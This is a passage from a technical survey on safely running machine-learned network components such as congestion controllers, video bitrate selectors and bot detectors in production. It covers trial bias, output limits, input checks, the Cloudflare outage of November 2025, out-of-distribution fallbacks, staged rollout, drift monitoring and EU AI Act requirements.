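Trials are most misleading when a new controller gains speed by taking capacity from other users. Suppose two users share a 10 Mbps link and get 5 Mbps each. A trial gives one of them a more aggressive controller, which takes 7 Mbps and leaves 3. If the other user is in the comparison group, the company measures the new controller as more than twice as fast, although the link carries no more data than before. If the other user is a neighbour on another company's video call, the loss does not appear in the trial data at all. Once everyone has the new controller, each user gets 5 Mbps again at best, and the measured gain disappears.

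Mazilu and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen with Orca on links with short queues. Orca would look very good in a small trial among Cubic users because it would take bandwidth from their traffic. If everyone adopted Orca, its flows would compete with one another and often share the link unevenly. Puffer was less prone to this problem because its main trial compared streaming algorithms that all used the same congestion controller, and its viewers probably rarely shared a slow link.

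A company can better estimate the effect of full adoption by assigning whole regions to one controller, so that most users who share a link use the same one. This leaves far fewer independent units to compare, which widens the margin of error again. It also requires measurements of other traffic on the link, which a company that runs only the servers usually cannot make.

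## Running a learned component in production

Even a large trial can miss rare faults, so operators need safeguards that keep working after the trial ends. Some act on the model's individual decisions, and others act on updates to the model.

### Limiting what the model may do

The simplest safeguard restricts the model's output. Orca's neural network, for example, can scale the congestion window that Cubic computes up or down by at most a factor of four. Such a limit works even if nobody knows why the model errs, and it takes almost no computing time. However, it reduces performance whenever the right decision lies outside the allowed range.

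A fixed limit ignores how full the buffer is, though, and requesting the sharpest video is reckless when the buffer is empty. *SafeSABR* (2026), a system for streaming over Starlink's satellite connections, therefore checks each request against a cautious prediction of the download speed. Suppose the buffer holds five seconds of video, a segment lasts four seconds and the predicted speed is 4 Mbps. If the model selects the 8 Mbps version, the segment contains 32 megabits and takes eight seconds to arrive, so the video freezes for three. The checker instead moves down the list of bitrates to the first safe one, perhaps 3 Mbps, which takes three seconds. If no version is safe, it requests the lowest. The video can still freeze if the prediction is too high. If the speed drops to 1 Mbps, even the 3 Mbps version takes 12 seconds to arrive.

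*SafeLink-Agent* (2026) adds similar checks to three learned players, including SABR and Pensieve, without retraining them. The tests used deliberately hard connections. With SABR, a rule that became stricter when the buffer was low or the link looked risky reduced the share of severely disrupted sessions to 11.01 per cent, from 12.33 per cent with a fixed rule. It also lowered the overall quality score by about 1 per cent. Pensieve did better on both measures with checks than without them, because avoiding long freezes raised the quality score more than the lost sharpness lowered it.

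Hè and colleagues applied their correction rules, described earlier for Sage, to Park, a learned load balancer that assigns incoming jobs to servers. Under the conditions their search found, Park sent 76 per cent of all jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of its decisions. When this pattern occurs, the rules restrict Park's choice to a set of servers that includes the idle ones. The first round of rules removed 79 per cent of the performance gap. Checking the rules takes extra time, and in Sage it raised the share of the 10-millisecond decision time used from 41 per cent to about half.

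### Checking the inputs

Input checks catch obvious errors, such as a negative delay, a missing field or a file of the wrong size. They take little compute, but engineers have to update them whenever the format changes, and they miss wrong values that look plausible. The system also needs a rule for what to do when a check fails.

A faulty file caused the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 because there was no good second rule. The file listed the features for the bot-detection model, and a database query generated it every five minutes. The query asked for the columns of a table without naming the database, which had worked because only one database was visible to it. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access rights, and the query began to return the columns of a second database as well, which more than doubled the length of the file.

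The program that reads the file checked the number of features against its limit. But it had no code to handle a failed check, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring arm, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

The fault was hard to recognise because engineers were updating the database in stages. Every five minutes, a run produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it queried, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. The team first suspected an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

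| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic (the report's introduction gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | A bypass reduces the effect on two other services |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the cause |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place and most traffic flows again |
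| 17:06 | All services work normally |

According to Cloudflare's own timeline, engineers took more than two hours to find the cause and another 53 minutes to remove its main effect.

This file would have crashed the program around the detector even if the detector had been perfectly accurate, resisted every evasion attack and been certified for every property in the last few sections. Tests of a model's robustness do not cover the database query, the file format or the error handling.

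On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had another global outage, this time involving a control flag in its configuration system. In both outages, code assumed that its input would be valid, so the first is not evidence that learned components are more fragile than others. But the learned model in the first outage needed frequent updates, which gave a bad file many chances to appear.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

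A valid input can still be unlike anything in the training data. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested whether a program could detect this during a video and switch from Pensieve, a learned player, to a simpler algorithm. The simpler algorithm chose video quality based on how full the buffer was.

They compared three warning signals:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A program learns the boundary of normal download speeds from the training data. It looks at the average and the variation of recent speeds, and raises an alarm if they fall outside the boundary three times in a row.
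- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of Pensieve train on the same data from different random starting weights. If they recommend very different qualities, the situation is probably one for which the data gave no clear answer.
- **Disagreement about prospects.** Five neural networks learn to predict how well Pensieve will do from each situation. If their predictions diverge in an unstable way, the program raises an alarm.

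For the two disagreement signals, the program drops the two outputs furthest from the average and measures how the disagreement among the remaining three varies over five decisions.

Rotman and colleagues used six datasets of download speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated from random distributions. They trained on each dataset and tested on all six, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. To compare the three signals fairly, they set the alarm thresholds so that all three performed equally well on matched data.

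When the training and test data matched, Pensieve beat the buffer-based algorithm on all six collections. The guarded versions performed between the two because false alarms sometimes switched them to the buffer-based algorithm. On mismatched data, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer-based algorithm and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results on the mismatched pairs. Checking for unfamiliar inputs gave the best average and the best worst-case result. Disagreement about prospects gave the best single result, since it can keep Pensieve running when conditions are new but its decisions are still good. Disagreement about actions was the weakest signal, with an average below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good strategies. If so,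 the copies would disagree even on familiar data, and the threshold would have to be set too high to catch real problems.

The best signal for safety was also the fastest to train. It took under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and about four hours for each prediction network. All three signals needed only a few milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for a video player that decides every few seconds. A congestion controller with a 10-millisecond deadline would have less time to spare.

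The results are encouraging but preliminary. Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs have real recordings on both sides. In the artificial collections, each speed is drawn independently of the one before, so these collections may be easier to tell apart from real traffic than one mobile network is from another. The first signal also uses only download speeds. If a service started to encode its videos differently, Pensieve would receive unfamiliar segment sizes and the signal might not react.

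Later systems mostly leave the learned controller in charge and correct individual decisions that look dangerous, as *SafeSABR*, *SafeLink-Agent* and the rules by Hè and colleagues do. This keeps more of the model's advantage than handing over control, but it protects only against dangers that the rules describe. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can react to a danger nobody anticipated.

Robotics has a third approach. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a controller by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states the system could soon reach and switches to a safe controller if any is dangerous. That calculation requires a good model of how the system responds, which engineers seldom have for a network link shared with other users' traffic.

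### Setting the switching threshold

A more sensitive alarm is less likely to leave the learned controller running when it should not be, but it also switches the controller off more often when it would have performed better. The right sensitivity depends on how common unfamiliar conditions are.

Suppose the fallback scores 4 points worse than the learned controller in familiar conditions, and the learned controller scores 40 points worse than the fallback in unfamiliar ones. Let p be the share of time with unfamiliar conditions, f the share of familiar time with a false alarm and m the share of unfamiliar time without an alarm. Compared with always choosing the better of the two, the average loss is

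loss = (1 − p) × f × 4 + p × m × 40.

With p = 5 per cent, f = 10 per cent and m = 15 per cent, the loss with the fallback is 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68 points. Without the fallback, the loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, so switching removes about two-thirds of it.

| Set-up | Loss if 0.5% of time is unfamiliar | Loss if 5% is | Loss if 20% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller only | 0.20 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
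| Fallback only | 3.98 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Sensitive alarm (f = 30%, m = 5%) | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Middle setting (f = 10%, m = 15%) | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1.52 |
| Tolerant alarm (f = 2%, m = 50%) | 0.18 | 1.08 | 4.06 |

Each of the three settings is the best in one column. In the first column, the middle setting does more harm than good. It becomes beneficial overall only once unfamiliar conditions are present about 1.2 per cent of the time.

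An operator can measure f on ordinary traffic, but not p or m, because there is no representative sample of conditions that have not yet occurred. Traces from a search program give a rough estimate of m. Rotman and colleagues set their thresholds by performance on familiar data, which controls the performance lost to false alarms but not the rate of missed alarms.

The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of switching. Waiting for three alarms in a row prevents a single odd measurement from causing a switch, but with four-second segments, the learned player controls about 12 more seconds of video before the switch. If the alarm keeps starting and stopping, viewers see the quality jump back and forth.

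Averages can also hide the short, severe losses that a fallback is meant to limit. An operator who could not tolerate a loss of 40 points for even an hour should accept more false alarms than the table's recommended settings allow. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it. For example, Namyar and colleagues ran two hand-written routing rules side by side, and both failed on some traffic. A fallback that rarely runs can also stop working without anyone noticing, so operators need to switch to it deliberately from time to time.

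### Releasing changes gradually and going back

In a gradual release, operators send a new model, file or setting to a small share of machines and watch for problems before continuing. If the first group carries 1 per cent of the traffic and monitoring stops a bad file after ten minutes, the harm equals about six seconds of a full outage, whereas Cloudflare's outage lasted three hours.

In 2026, Cloudflare reported that most of its internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic monitoring and reversal, as new software already did. If a machine cannot read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one. If there is no old file, it lets traffic through without a bot score. Cloudflare expects that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

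Releasing in stages delays updates. If a file has to spend ten minutes in each of five groups, the last group gets protection against a new kind of bot 40 minutes after the first. Cloudflare limits the delay by updating the least critical groups quickly and the most critical ones slowly. For Workers, its service for running customers' programs, customers who pay nothing get each change first, so they bear most of the risk. Even with stages, the Workers release process ran more than 50 times in one week.

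Gradual release fails when the problem doesn't appear in the first group. A fault may take weeks to develop, or need a kind of traffic that the first group lacks. An aggressive congestion controller can look best at the start, while most competing traffic still uses a gentler one. A half-finished change can also cause confusing, intermittent faults, as the staged database update in November did.

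Rolling back quickly requires an intact earlier version of both the programs and their data, and a practised way to restore them. During the outage, engineers moved two services to an older version of the traffic software. This helped, but the bad file affected that version too, and it gave every request a score of zero. A marker for "no score" would have let each customer decide how to handle those requests.

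Rollback tools must also keep working during a failure. Most users could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel during the outage because the login page relied on a service that was down. The company has since built backup access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

Keeping the old file is safe for hours but not indefinitely, since it doesn't cover the newest bots. Letting traffic through unscored keeps websites available but removes a defence, which could give an attacker a reason to cause the failure. For each component, someone has to decide in advance whether an outage or an unprotected service is worse.

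### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual change in traffic that makes a model less accurate. An engineer can monitor it by comparing the model's inputs, mix of outputs and errors from one week to the next, whereas the warning signals above are meant to catch sudden anomalies in a single connection.

Errors are the most useful of the three, if the correct answers become known soon enough. Fugu's predicted download times can be checked within seconds, but the operators of an intrusion detector may never learn about the attacks it missed. Suppose a detector faces 1,000 attacks a day, catches 800 and raises 200 false alarms, so that analysts confirm 80 per cent of its alerts. A year later it catches only 400 of the 1,000 daily attacks and raises 100 false alarms. Analysts still confirm 80 per cent of its alerts, although missed attacks have tripled from 200 to 600 a day.

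Checking a random sample of the traffic that raised no alarm would hardly help to find missed attacks. With 600 missed attacks among ten million flows, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one. Periodically sending harmless copies of known attacks through the network is more practical, but it tests only whether the detector catches those attacks.

Changes in the inputs are easy to detect and often harmless. A new phone model, for example, can alter packet sizes across the network without affecting the classifier. Retraining after every such change adds repeated work and new risks, because each retrained model needs new tests and proofs and may have learned from an attacker's traffic. The Puffer results also suggest that frequent retraining can bring little benefit. When a drift alarm goes off, it is better to measure accuracy on a small set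 of newly labelled traffic first, and to retrain only if accuracy has fallen.

### Are operators still reluctant?

Willinger, Gupta and colleagues wrote in *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023) that operators had remained "very reluctant" to use machine learning in their production networks. They attributed this mainly to operators having to trust models blindly, without knowing how they work or when they fail, when a wrong decision could lose revenue or contracts or disrupt essential services. They cited no survey of operators, and they offered their own tools, Trustee and netUnicorn, as part of the solution.

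The claim is too broad by 2026. Cloudflare uses a model to score every request on its network, a large public cloud uses two models to place virtual machines, and Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba run language-model systems for network operations. A commercial video service tested LingXi on 8 per cent of its traffic.

In several of these cases, though, the operator gave the model only part of the decision. Cloudflare's customers choose what to do with a bot score, a hand-written rule places the virtual machines, and LingXi adjusts one setting of an existing algorithm. Deutsche Telekom plans to keep human approval for critical changes. The published evidence for learned congestion controllers such as Orca, Sage and Canopy comes from research tests, not from production traffic. In May 2026, Hè and colleagues were still writing about what an operator would need to know to justify using one.

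*A NetAI Manifesto (Part II)*, by Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, distinguishes over-trust, which means giving a system more freedom than its abilities justify, from under-reliance, which means restricting a system that could do more. The 2026 examples suggest that many operators accept some under-reliance to avoid over-trust. The number is unknown because the evidence comes mostly from large companies that chose to describe their successes, and a company that tried a model and removed it has little reason to publish.

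### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

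Most learned components in this field therefore seem to fall outside the high-risk rules. Choosing video quality is plainly performance optimisation, and so is setting an ordinary sender's rate. Routing is less clear, because a model that directs traffic on a network carrying emergency calls could endanger lives if it failed, and the exception might apply. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission does not treat the examples as exhaustive.

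For systems that do qualify, Article 15 of the Act covers three subjects:

- **Accuracy.** The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.
- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both its own and those of its surroundings. The European Commission's *Article 15* page names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must deal with the risk that biased outputs become its future training data.
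- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists poisoning, evasion and theft of the model among the attacks to consider.

The article sets no minimum score and doesn't say how to split the test data, so a provider with a classifier like the one Sharma and colleagues tested could report a macro-F1 of 0.992 or 0.567, depending on the split. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. The 2026 amendment left Article 15 itself unchanged but added a cross-reference to the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products. A system that meets that law's conditions now counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The cross-reference doesn't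 cover accuracy or robustness.

The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, rather than 2 August 2026 as first planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Neither the exemption nor its explanatory recital specifies whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, which matters for any model that its operator updates weekly.
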